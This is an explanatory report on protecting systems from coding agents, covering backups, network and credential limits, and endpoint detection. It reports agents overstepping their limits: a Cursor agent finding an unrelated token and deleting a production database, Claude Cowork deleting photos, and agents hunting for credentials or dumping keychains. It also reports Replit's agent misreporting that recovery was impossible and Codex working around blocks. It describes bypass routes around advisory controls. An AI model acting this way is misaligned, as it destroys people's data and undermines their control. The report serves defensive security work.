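Files outside the repository are a large gap, because 42% of the cases whose scope Zhong and colleagues could establish involved harm outside the project. The `.git` folder is another. In the September junction case, Git's index survived and still listed thousands of file names, but the deletion had removed the stored contents needed to restore the files.

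OpenAI advises developers to commit or set aside their own changes before giving Codex a task, and then to commit often. This saves the developer's work and makes the agent's changes easy to identify. Pushing those commits to a server also protects them if the agent deletes the whole repository.

Many harnesses have their own undo command, but it may not reverse every change the agent made. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness whose undo log records only changes made through the agent's file tools, so it would miss an `rm` command run in the shell. The harness also compares Git snapshots, which can catch more changes.

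*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features in coding agents and similar systems. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Rollback features fully restored the work in one of 15 reports. Most of the evidence comes from bug reports, so these counts don't measure how often recovery fails. An Aider user who undid a bad edit lost their own uncommitted work, and Kilo Code's revert feature left a sub-agent's edits in place. A developer should test the undo command on a disposable project before depending on it.

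### Why deleted files often stay lost

On a traditional hard disk, deleting a file usually only marks its space as free. The contents stay there until something overwrites them, so recovery software can often find them.

A solid-state drive (SSD) has to erase a block of storage before it can write there again. To save time later, the operating system sends the drive a TRIM command listing the space that is no longer needed. The drive can then erase that space in the background, and many drives immediately start returning zeros for any read of it.

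The CyberSec Guru, a security website, describes a Claude Code user whose recovery tools could list the lost files but returned their contents as zeros. The file names were recoverable because Windows keeps them in a separate table, which survived. In a forum post, *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, a user reports that most of the recovered documents were partly overwritten and some were filled with zeros. Immediately stopping all work may save files on a hard disk but may be too late on an SSD.

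### Snapshots and offline backups

A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs use copy-on-write to do this and keep the old data as long as a snapshot refers to it. The system doesn't treat that data as free space, so TRIM doesn't remove it. Hourly snapshots would limit the loss of uncommitted edits to about an hour's work.

Restoring a whole snapshot can lose more data because it also reverses good changes made since the snapshot was taken. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested this on small text files that someone had edited after the agent. Restoring the snapshot brought back the original text but discarded the later edits. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, kept later edits that were in different paragraphs from the agent's and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. After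 a mistaken deletion, copying the missing files out of the snapshot is usually safer than rolling back the disk.

Snapshots are normally stored on the same disk as the files, so a drive failure destroys both, and an agent with administrator rights might delete the snapshots. An agent may also be able to change or delete backups on a disk that stays plugged in. It can't reach an offline backup, such as an unplugged disk. An online backup service can give similar protection if the laptop's credentials can't be used to delete old versions.

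### Why some losses came back

Docker reports that a Mac user lost a home directory in December 2025 after asking for a clean-up of an old repository, and that nothing was recoverable because TRIM had already cleared the SSD.

A few weeks later, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. He allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. The commands bypassed the Trash, as `rm` had on the other Mac. Davidov got the photos back because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

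In the junction case, neither Git nor a remote copy could restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the project's file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of remote backups. Recovery in these cases depended on having another copy that the deletion hadn't reached, and Davidov had one mostly by luck.

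In Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, all three full recoveries involved databases or cloud systems, while none of the six losses on people's own computers was fully reversed. Adversa AI sells a security product and nine cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern is plausible because companies tend to back up their servers more carefully than their laptops.

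After Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, it told the company's founder, Jason Lemkin, that rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked. Agents can be wrong about what is recoverable, so it is better to try the restore than to rely on what they say.

### Leaks and changes to remote systems

None of these measures reverses a leak. If the agent publishes a password, restoring the laptop leaves the password public, and the developer has to change it. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a command reads a sensitive file, instead of relying on undo.

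Actions on remote systems are often just as hard to take back. Researchers have built systems that respond to a failed step by taking a second action to undo its effect, such as cancelling a booking. Hapuarachchi found no such feature for agents' actions in any of the 38 coding agents and similar products studied. Sandlock can discard a command's file changes but cannot undo requests the command has already sent.

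## Network rules and credentials

Limits on network access and credentials can prevent leaks and remote changes that no backup can reverse. Egress control limits where a process can connect, and credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, determine what it can do there.

Network rules and credential limits each cover a gap left by the other. An agent that can connect only to one cloud provider can still delete every database there if it finds a powerful enough token. An agent without any tokens can still post source code on a public site that accepts anonymous uploads.

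### Network limits that programs can ignore

Many command-line tools check environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` for the address of a proxy, a program that makes web connections on their behalf. In the first version of Codex's Windows sandbox, which had to work without administrator rights, Wiesen's team at OpenAI pointed these variables at a port on the laptop where no proxy was running, so tools that followed them could not connect.

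Git can also connect through SSH, so the team set another variable that made those connections fail immediately. The team also put a folder of dummy `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real programs in the Windows `PATH`. Ordinary developer tools would then fail inside the sandbox, and the user would have to approve anything that needed the internet.

The environment variables and dummy `ssh` stopped a lot of normal traffic, but Wiesen calls the limits only "advisory". Many legitimate programs don't read the environment variables because they use their own networking code or lack proxy support. A script that uploads test results could therefore get through even if neither its author nor the agent was trying to avoid the limit. An agent could also mistake the dummy `ssh` for a faulty installation and call the real one by its full path.

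With an enforced limit, the operating system refuses the connection whichever program asks for it.

### Why one firewall rule needed two new accounts

Windows Firewall can enforce a block, but the team could not write a rule that covered the agent's commands and nothing else.

| Possible basis for the rule | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| The sandbox's own identifier, `sandbox-write` | The firewall can't match identifiers on a token's restricted list |
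| The program `codex.exe` | The rule would miss Git, Python and everything else the agent starts |
| The program `python.exe` | The rule would also block the developer's own Python |
| The developer's account | The rule would block everything the developer runs |
| A port or address | The aim was to block all outbound traffic, but only from these commands |

The team solved this by running the commands as a different user. Codex's set-up now creates two local Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the first account but not the second. Python run under the offline account can't connect, even if it ignores every proxy variable, while the developer's own Python in another window works normally.

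Codex could not reliably start a restricted process under a different account, so it starts a small helper program as the sandbox user. The helper then creates the restricted token and starts the command. Codex encrypts the passwords of the two accounts and stores them where neither account can read them, so that a command can't use them to move from the offline account to the online one.

On a managed laptop that doesn't allow the new accounts, Codex can fall back to the original design, but this makes the network limits advisory again.

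### A filtering proxy and its domain list

A complete block is too strict for many tasks, because installing a package or fetching a colleague's changes needs a connection. The usual compromise is a filtering proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and connects only to domains on a list. Anthropic's documentation explains how Claude Code's works. Suppose the agent runs `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages:

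1. The operating system starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets its own network environment with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. `npm` reads the proxy's address from the environment variables and asks it for `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The proxy compares that name with the allowed and denied domains.
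4. If the list allows the name, the proxy opens the connection. If the name is new, Claude Code normally asks the developer, and the command waits.

OpenAI's prototype relied on the same variables, but a program that ignored them connected directly to the internet. Here, such a program can't connect at all, which is safer but breaks some harmless tools. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore the variables, so they can't reach even an allowed host. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have no file limits either. A developer who needs one database connection may therefore give up much more protection than the task requires.

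Codex has one setting for network access and another for the filtering proxy. OpenAI lists three combinations:

| Network access | Filtering proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Commands have no network access, and the proxy does nothing |
| On | Off | Commands can connect anywhere |
| On | On | Commands can reach only the destinations that the rules allow |

The second combination is easy to choose by accident, because the proxy is off by default. A developer who turns on network access to install one package turns it on for every destination, and a domain list has no effect while the proxy is off. If the proxy is on but there is no list, commands can't reach any outside site. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer way to configure Codex, warns that turning on the network there also gives full access by default, and recommends adding domain rules.

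In Codex network rules, `example.com` matches only that name, while `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself. If an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule wins.

The Codex proxy also blocks connections to the laptop itself and to private networks unless the user makes an exception. This helps prevent accidents, such as a script meant to empty a test database connecting to the developer's working database on the same machine. The proxy checks which address an allowed domain name resolves to, but an attacker who controls the domain might change the address after the check. OpenAI recommends an additional, lower-level control for anyone worried about this.

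A proxy for shell commands does not filter all of an agent's network traffic. Claude Code's domain list doesn't limit its built-in web-fetching tool, and MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. GitHub's firewall for its cloud coding agent also excludes MCP servers.

Claude Code's full-access mode also lets commands connect to domains outside the allowlist without asking, even when the sandbox is on. Two settings prevent this. `strictAllowlist` refuses every unlisted domain, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same but also ignores any domains that developers have added to the list themselves. A company that depends on its allowlist should use `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

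Even a good list of allowed domains tends to grow, because a developer who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" allows the domain in future sessions too. Auto mode can avoid this because Claude names the hosts a command needs, the automated reviewer considers them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command finishes.

### Package registries on the list

Agents download packages so often that vendors offer ready-made lists of allowed domains. GitHub's default list includes sources of operating-system packages, container images and programming libraries. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list for Codex cloud includes the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, but also `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `azure.com` and `google.com`. Willison commented in June 2025 that any of the list's 71 domains might offer an unexpected way to send data out.

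A registry that serves downloads usually accepts uploads as well. `npm install` and `npm publish` contact the same host by default, so a network rule that allows the domain allows both commands. If a developer asks an agent to make a private library available on a second laptop, an overeager agent might publish it to the public registry, provided it can find a token with permission to publish.

Codex cloud can also limit requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. Programs can then ask for pages and files but can't use POST or PUT, the usual methods for uploads. This would stop `npm publish`. The restriction is less effective against an attacker, who can put a stolen password in the URL of a GET request. A mistake is much less likely to leak data that way.

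A proxy can't read the method of an encrypted request without decrypting it. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt requests by default, so it can identify which host a command contacted but not what the command sent.

### Private work and public posts on the same site

Code hosts are harder to restrict than registries because developers need to upload to them. The domain `github.com` covers both a company's private repositories and millions of public ones. Docker warns that allowing it gives an agent access to any content there, including content that strangers have posted, and that the agent could use the site to send data out. OpenAI notes in its permissions guide that domain rules "do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy".

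Anthropic describes an incident of this kind among its own staff. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the action and asked the user what to do next.

This was an overeager action. The agent was still trying to deliver the report, but nobody had said the public could read it. Anthropic doesn't name the site. A list of allowed domains would have stopped the upload only if the site wasn't on it, and a team that uses a code-sharing site daily would probably have allowed it. In an earlier case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent prepared a command to post a script as a GitHub Gist, a page for sharing snippets of code, to get help debugging it.

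Catching these cases requires checking the exact destination. The command `git push origin main` doesn't show where it will send the code, because `origin` is a nickname stored in the project's Git settings. It also doesn't show whether the repository is public. Before a push or pull request command runs, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but a company can add its own GitHub organisation, storage and internal services.

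Auto mode also has separate rules for where the agent may send secrets and where it may send confidential information. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

These checks can distinguish a company's private repository from a stranger's public one, which a domain list can't do. But the reviewer is a language model and can misjudge an upload, whereas a proxy applies its list the same way every time. The two work best together, so that the proxy blocks most of the internet and the reviewer checks the remaining uploads.

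### The confused deputy

Once an agent has connected to a service, its credentials determine what it can do there. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of how a program misuses rights it legitimately holds. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own folder so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

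According to Hardy, the compiler had both its own right to write to its folder and the rights of the user who ran it. It should have used the user's rights for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which rights the operating system should apply. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there.

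Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give their holder the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't pass the compiler a capability for it.

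A coding agent also combines the rights granted by the developer's request, which covers one task, with those of the developer's account, which holds tokens for many tasks. When the agent uses one of those tokens, the server checks whether the token is valid but cannot determine which task the agent is using it for.

The comparison isn't exact, because Tymshare's user had no right to overwrite the billing file, whereas a developer usually has the right to delete the team's database but hasn't decided to. Hardy's remedy still applies, though. A harness that followed it would give the agent the token for the current task and prevent it from accessing the others.

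Most harnesses leave the agent to find its own credentials, and an agent may treat a missing permission as another technical problem to solve. One agent in Anthropic's log, for example, searched for other tokens after an authorisation error. Auto mode blocks such searches because a token the agent finds may belong to a different task.

### How a Cursor agent deleted a production database

On 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms, searched for a token and found one. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

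The code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, and the request deleted the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

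Railway's backups of the volume also appeared to be gone, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Both causes of harm contributed. Nobody had asked for a deletion or a search for tokens, and the agent also treated the deletion as limited to staging. The only evidence for the second point is the agent's own later explanation. The agent's deletion request is much better documented, because Railway has published it too.

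Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's different account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the company offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even a single environment within it. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed.

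That addresses only part of Crane's complaint. A token for the staging environment might have kept the agent away from production, unless the two environments shared the volume. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of these three as limited to one kind of action. PocketOS wanted a token that could only change domains. A project token with production access might still have been able to delete the database.

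Railway recovered the data, according to Crane's update of 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the old deletion route had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API erased them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay protects against mistaken deletions whatever token the agent uses, and Railway doesn't have to work out whether a person or an agent sent the request.

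Cursor's agent also had written instructions, which by its own account included a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Crane concluded that such text is advisory and that the limits have to be enforced through the API and the tokens. OpenAI's proxy variables had the same weakness, because they worked only on programs that followed them.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

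A narrow token limits which systems its holder can reach, what the holder can do there, or both. For a coding agent, both limits usually matter. Read-only access to production lets an agent investigate a fault without being able to delete anything, though the agent may still be able to disclose customers' data. Full access to staging lets it test a repair, and the worst it can do is destroy the test copy.

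A short-lived token expires soon after the service issues it. If PocketOS's domain token had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But expiry doesn't prevent a mistake made while the token still works, and the agent made this one in nine seconds.

Railway's MCP server avoids leaving tokens on the laptop. The developer logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent with a shell can still send requests to the ordinary API if it can read an old token, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. A team that moves to such a system also has to revoke its old tokens.

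The agent is also a poor choice for deciding how much access it needs. Anthropic's staff once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role.

An agent that inherits a person's permissions can also avoid checks meant for people. According to Adversa AI's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a production environment in December 2025, and a cost-tracking service was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Kiro's changes to production normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited unusually broad permissions from the engineer it was working for, so the request for approval never came up.

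Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI. It blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. On either account, the permissions were too broad. Adversa AI recommends giving agents their own identity and permissions, so that an engineer's exceptional rights don't pass to every agent the engineer starts.

Narrow tokens also make up for a weakness of domain lists, which don't limit what an agent does on a permitted domain. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns users to check what an agent's credentials allow on each one. If the agent's GitHub token covers only one private repository, the agent can't use it to publish code elsewhere on GitHub, even though the proxy allows the whole domain.

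### Keys that the agent can use but not read

Even a narrow token can leak if the agent can read it. A command might print it, write it to a log or copy it to another machine. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. One solution is to keep the real token outside the sandbox and let a proxy add it to the agent's requests.

Claude Code on the web, the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. Git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a credential that works only there. The proxy checks the credential and the operation, for example whether a push goes to the branch set for that session. It then adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub. OpenSSH's monitor protects its signing key in much the same way.

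On a laptop, Claude Code offers a more general version called masking. The developer lists a variable such as `GH_TOKEN`, and sandboxed commands receive a placeholder instead of its value. When a command sends the placeholder to a permitted host, the proxy replaces it with the real value. If the agent prints its environment variables or saves them to a file, it exposes only the placeholder.

Masking takes some care to set up:

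- **Encryption:** the proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic to make the swap, which requires an experimental setting. Without it, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails.
- **Destinations:** the developer can name the hosts that may receive the real token. If the developer names none, the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed domain.
- **Files:** on Linux, commands can read a copy of a credential file with the secret replaced. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file completely, so tools that need it don't work in the sandbox.
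- **Missed secrets:** a developer can mask only part of a file by describing what the secret looks like. If the description matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets commands read the real file.

Masking a token prevents its disclosure but not its misuse. If PocketOS had masked its Railway token and allowed the agent to contact Railway, the proxy would have inserted the real value in the deletion request, and Railway would still have deleted the database. To prevent misuse, either the token needs narrow permissions or the proxy has to examine the operation, as Anthropic's Git proxy does.

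### Rules about who may read a credential file

Blocking access to a credential file is simpler than masking it. Blocking would have kept the PocketOS agent from finding its token, if someone had listed that file. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files, so the developer has to name each file or folder and add a separate permission rule for the agent's own file-reading tool. Codex can deny every file that matches a pattern such as `**/*.env`. On Linux and Windows, a setting can limit how many folders deep Codex looks for matches, and files below that depth may remain readable.

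These rules apply to every command in the sandbox, so blocking `.env` may break project tests that need the database password in it. A more useful rule would let the tests, but not the agent, read the file.

According to North Pole Security, administrators can use Santa, the allowlisting tool for macOS, to specify which applications, identified by their signatures, may read SSH keys, browser cookies or other sensitive files. For example, a rule could allow only the browser to open its cookies, which would block a Python script written by an agent. Santa works across the whole Mac, so it can also cover the parts of an agent that run outside the sandbox.

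Allowing only an approved program to read a credential still leaves a confused deputy problem if the agent can start that program. For example, a rule that lets only `ssh` read the SSH keys stops the agent from printing them, but the agent can still run `ssh` to log in to a server with them.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, studied this problem in a research group's fluid simulation software. Some source files contained unpublished or licensed models that the compiler had to read to build the program. The agent was not supposed to read those files, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account.

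Roy listed fifteen ways for the agent to get at a protected file and compared them with the group's Claude Code set-up. The container stopped none of them, since the files had to be inside it for the build. The permission rules and the sandbox did better:

| What blocks the route | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Printing the file with `cat` |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Opening the file from Python |
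| Permission rules only | 1 | Using the agent's built-in file reader |
| Neither | 5 | Asking the compiler to print the file |

The last row includes `gfortran -E`, which makes the Fortran compiler print the preprocessed source. The compiler must be able to read the file for the build, and the agent can use that access to display it. The agent could also retrieve an earlier version of the file from Git, run a build step that prints it, or read it through an MCP server or a hook.

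Lists of forbidden commands did not solve the problem. Over five weeks, the group's list grew from 14 rules to 586, and from 10 command names to 145. The last revision added 30 rules but no new command names, because the existing rules for fifteen commands covered a protected folder but not a protected file.

Most of this is reasoning about how the controls work. Roy classified the routes alone, for one installation, and had seen only two of them refused in practice. The count of five gaps doesn't measure how often an agent would use them. But the main argument doesn't depend on the counts, because a path rule applies the same way whichever program is reading, and a permission that child processes inherit applies to both the compiler and the agent that started it.

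Roy writes as an ordinary user, but a company's administrators can do more. For instance, they can use SELinux, a Linux security system, to deny the agent's processes access to a file while allowing the compiler to read it. The compiler's output from any useful build would still reveal something about the files, because error messages include lines of source code and the finished program contains the models' numerical constants.

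The alternative is a broker, a service under a second account that holds the protected files and runs the build. The agent may only request a build of a particular version of the code, using build instructions it can't change, and receives a filtered reply. If the broker reports only success or failure, the agent can't see what to fix. If it passes on the compiler's messages, it also exposes any protected lines they quote. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the build instructions. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files rarely change, and has left the compiler route open in the group's own set-up.

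The same arrangement, in which a broker holds the secret and acts for the agent, works better for credentials than for source code. Compiler messages are useful partly because they quote the source file, but the reply to a Git push doesn't need to contain the token. The broker can therefore pass complete error messages to the agent without revealing the token.

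## Detecting harmful agent behaviour

Limits on files, connections and credentials work only if someone has set them up in advance. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software depends less on foresight because it monitors what programs do and reacts to suspicious behaviour.

EDR is good at detecting some dangerous agent actions, such as reading stored passwords. But agents also trigger many alerts while doing harmless work, and a mistaken deletion may not trigger an alert at all.

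### How EDR infers an attack from behaviour

Scanning for known malicious files doesn't catch an attacker who uses none. The Hacker News cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers were using valid passwords and trusted tools. EDR rules therefore describe behaviour, such as decrypting the passwords saved in a browser or setting a program to start with the computer. Some rules block the action, while others silently record it so that analysts can later piece together a longer sequence.

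EDR also records which process started which. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of a document editor that starts a shell. Shells are normal on a developer's laptop, but a document editor rarely has a good reason to open one, so this suggests a malicious document.

An agent is often several steps away from the process that causes an alert. For example, Claude Code might start a shell that starts Python, and a rule that checked only Python's immediate parent would find the shell, not Claude Code. One detection rule from Elastic, a security company, instead lists every AI tool in the data and searches for those tools among all the ancestors of a process that raised an alert.

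Finding an agent in the process tree is weak evidence of harmful behaviour, because coding agents start shells all day. Even recognising an agent from behaviour alone is difficult. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they do the same things on the machine and differ only in identity, for instance in which online service they contact. A script that runs commands on instructions from a language model can have a twin that gets its instructions from an ordinary web service.

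Canale and Soulis tested two rules that flag any process with an internet connection and a shell among its descendants. Both rules flagged every harmless program that resembled an agent. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service belongs to a model provider, flagged none of these programs. The detector establishes only that an agent is present, and the test used only 12 imitation agents and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation.

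### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data that the company's security software collected on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. It covers rules that fired on processes that coding agents started, directly or through other programs. Sophos counted machines instead of alerts, so one agent that triggered the same rule a thousand times would not distort the result.

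| Type of behaviour | Share of blocking-rule hits | Share of silent-rule hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (obtaining passwords, keys or tokens) | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution (running code in ways attackers favour) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (directing a compromised machine remotely) | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Another 4.1% of blocking-rule hits came from agents trying to run programs with a poor or unknown reputation. None of those Sophos examined appeared malicious. The silent rules for evasion and remote control fired so often because agents make network calls, start many child processes and write command lines that resemble an attacker's.

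The most common credential rule accounted for 42.6% of hits in its group. It fires when a process uses the Windows Data Protection API to decrypt credentials saved by a browser. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a popular collection of add-on skills for coding agents. One of its skills, which lets the agent operate a browser, used PowerShell to decrypt the browser's data.

Sophos considers this case almost certainly benign but thinks the detection was justified. The developer may well have wanted the agent to use a browser without knowing that this involved decrypting saved credentials.

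In another case, which looked worse, Claude Code was running in full-access mode (Sophos doesn't say whether a sandbox was on). It closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the credentials in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos writes that the listing alone would be enough to bring in an analyst.

Codex triggered a different group of rules while trying to download a Python installer from Python's official website. It used a built-in Windows program that attackers often misuse for downloads, and a rule blocked it. A second later it tried the same program with a different file location. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched to another built-in program, which a different rule blocked.

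According to Sophos, changing tools after a block used to be a good sign of a human attacker, because a simple script would fail. Agents now do it routinely. Sophos doesn't mention Codex receiving any explanation for the block, and an agent that receives only an error has little reason to think it should stop.

Sophos could not explain every case. In one, a rule blocked Cursor from using PowerShell to put a script in the Windows start-up folder, where it would have run at each login. The file name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm what it was for.

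The study, which Sophos calls a "first-pass, short signal dump", covers one vendor's customers for one week. Its percentages describe only machines where agents triggered a rule, so they don't measure how often a typical agent user triggers one. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines. The three largest blocking shares could come from as few as 73 machines, so a handful of machines could have changed them noticeably.

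### A tunnel that Elastic could not explain

Analysts can reconstruct most of an agent's session and still not know whether it was harmful. On 23 July 2026, Elastic followed two leads to the same developer's Mac. One was a connection to a domain with a bad reputation, and the other was a group of behaviour alerts. Claude Code was in use there, with settings that let it skip approval prompts. The records showed three main steps:

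1. A shell under Claude Code checked a login page at a public web address until the page responded. It then sent a user name and password and requested a summary of spending figures.
2. The session started a reverse tunnel. In a reverse tunnel, a program on the laptop opens an outgoing connection to a tunnel provider, which gives a service on the laptop a public address. Outsiders can then reach the service without any change to the firewall's incoming rules.
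3. The session installed several LaunchAgents, which are macOS settings files that start programs automatically. They kept the service and its tunnels running after a logout or restart, and one of them ran a check every 60 seconds.

The developer may have wanted to open a home-made advertising dashboard from another device, in which case the agent was testing the login. But the same steps could give an intruder lasting access to the application.

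Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Developers and attackers use the same free tunnel services. Malware that checks in with its controller also repeats a request until it gets an answer. The script contained a status message in Russian, which might suggest an attacker but could equally be in the developer's own language. Elastic's software had been flagging tunnel and VPN programs on the Mac as malicious since 20 July, but it sometimes flags legitimate commercial products too.

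The endpoint records Elastic was working from did not include the full command that started the tunnel, and the login checks had thrown away the server's replies. Endpoint records also don't contain the developer's request to the agent, which might have settled the question.

The LaunchAgents made the coding agent's involvement harder to see. One tunnel program triggered an alert while running under a shell and another later while running under `launchd`, the macOS process that starts LaunchAgents. An analyst who opened only the later alert would have found no coding agent among the program's ancestor processes.

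Elastic advises security teams not to close such alerts automatically just because Claude Code or Cursor is in the process tree, and to record both explanations if the evidence supports both. This is sensible because a login page open to the internet is a risk even if the developer asked for it. The team can shut the tunnel first and work out the intention afterwards.

### How harmless events bury real ones

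Suppose a company has a rule that fires when a program decrypts browser credentials. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In a typical month, the rule fires on two attacks and one harmless event, so 67% of its alerts are attacks. Then the developers start using coding agents, which add 40 harmless events a month. The rule now fires 43 times a month, and two of those alerts, or under 5%, are attacks.

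The rule still catches both attacks, but the analysts' job is much harder. At 15 minutes per alert, their monthly work on this rule grows from 45 minutes to almost 11 hours, and an analyst who has just closed 20 false alarms may not look carefully at the next alert.

Fishbein (2026) reports figures in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* from Intezer, a security company whose product sorts alerts automatically. Of about 16.9 million alerts, some 73,000 involved AI tools. Intezer classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks without an attacker, and 0.02% as real attacks.

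That would be roughly 15 real attacks, and a company's own agent caused none of them. They were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. The figures cover emails and account logins as well as activity on laptops, so they aren't directly comparable with Sophos's. AI tools caused only 0.43% of all alerts, although the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

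Severity labels didn't help much in sorting these alerts. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts rated critical, and the cause was a coding agent setting up a shell.

For an error-prone agent, the 5.8% matters most. In one of Fishbein's cases, an agent that needed one token wrote every password in the Mac's keychain to a temporary file. In another, Cursor saved a copy of a process's memory, which can contain passwords, apparently while trying to fix a bug. Both look like overeager actions. An analyst who checks only for an attacker would close these alerts as false alarms, even though the agent had put passwords at risk.

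### Security products that block agents by mistake

A false alarm disrupts a developer's work more if the security product also blocks the program. In the forum post *False Positive*, a user reports that SentinelOne's EDR software quarantined Google's Antigravity as ransomware, which is malware that encrypts files and demands payment. The user suspects that Antigravity's background agents set off the alarm by creating and changing files so quickly. The IT department at the user's company refused to make an exception until the program's worldwide reputation improved.

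Intezer found similar mistakes at several customers. Ransomware rules fired on the genuine Claude Desktop installer, even though Anthropic had digitally signed it. Another rule reported a possible remote-control connection when a process under Codex's sandbox program looked for a free port on the laptop and started a Python script. EDR software could therefore raise alarms about a sandbox that the company had installed for safety.

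Canale and Soulis warn that blocking agents without knowing who uses them pushes people towards less visible ways of running them. Running an agent inside a virtual machine is one example, because security software on the host can't see the agent's processes.

### Exempting agents or keeping the rules

Exempting known agents can reduce false alarms. The Hacker News suggests basing exemptions on the agent's process and its child processes, its workspace or temporary folder, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. A reputation check would have let Codex fetch the installer from Python's own website but still blocked the same tool from downloading from an unknown site.

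An exemption based only on the agent's process would cover nearly everything the agent runs, because nearly all of it descends from that process. This includes any script the agent writes, even a mistaken one, and anything a hijacked agent runs in the same way.

Sophos argues that other rules should keep firing, because some actions are risky whether a person or an agent takes them. Stored credentials are the clearest case. Elastic describes a Cursor agent that tried to extract decrypted passwords from a Mac's keychain and search them for tokens to a project tracker and MCP services, but endpoint controls blocked the attempt. Another Cursor agent found PocketOS's Railway token through the same kind of search. That token was in an ordinary file, so a keychain rule would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

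Even credential rules need exceptions. Elastic notes that Claude Code reads its own login token from the keychain, and that Anthropic documents this as normal. A rule that blocks every keychain read would break the agent. The exemption should cover only that token, because exempting all of Claude Code's reads would also allow it to copy every password.

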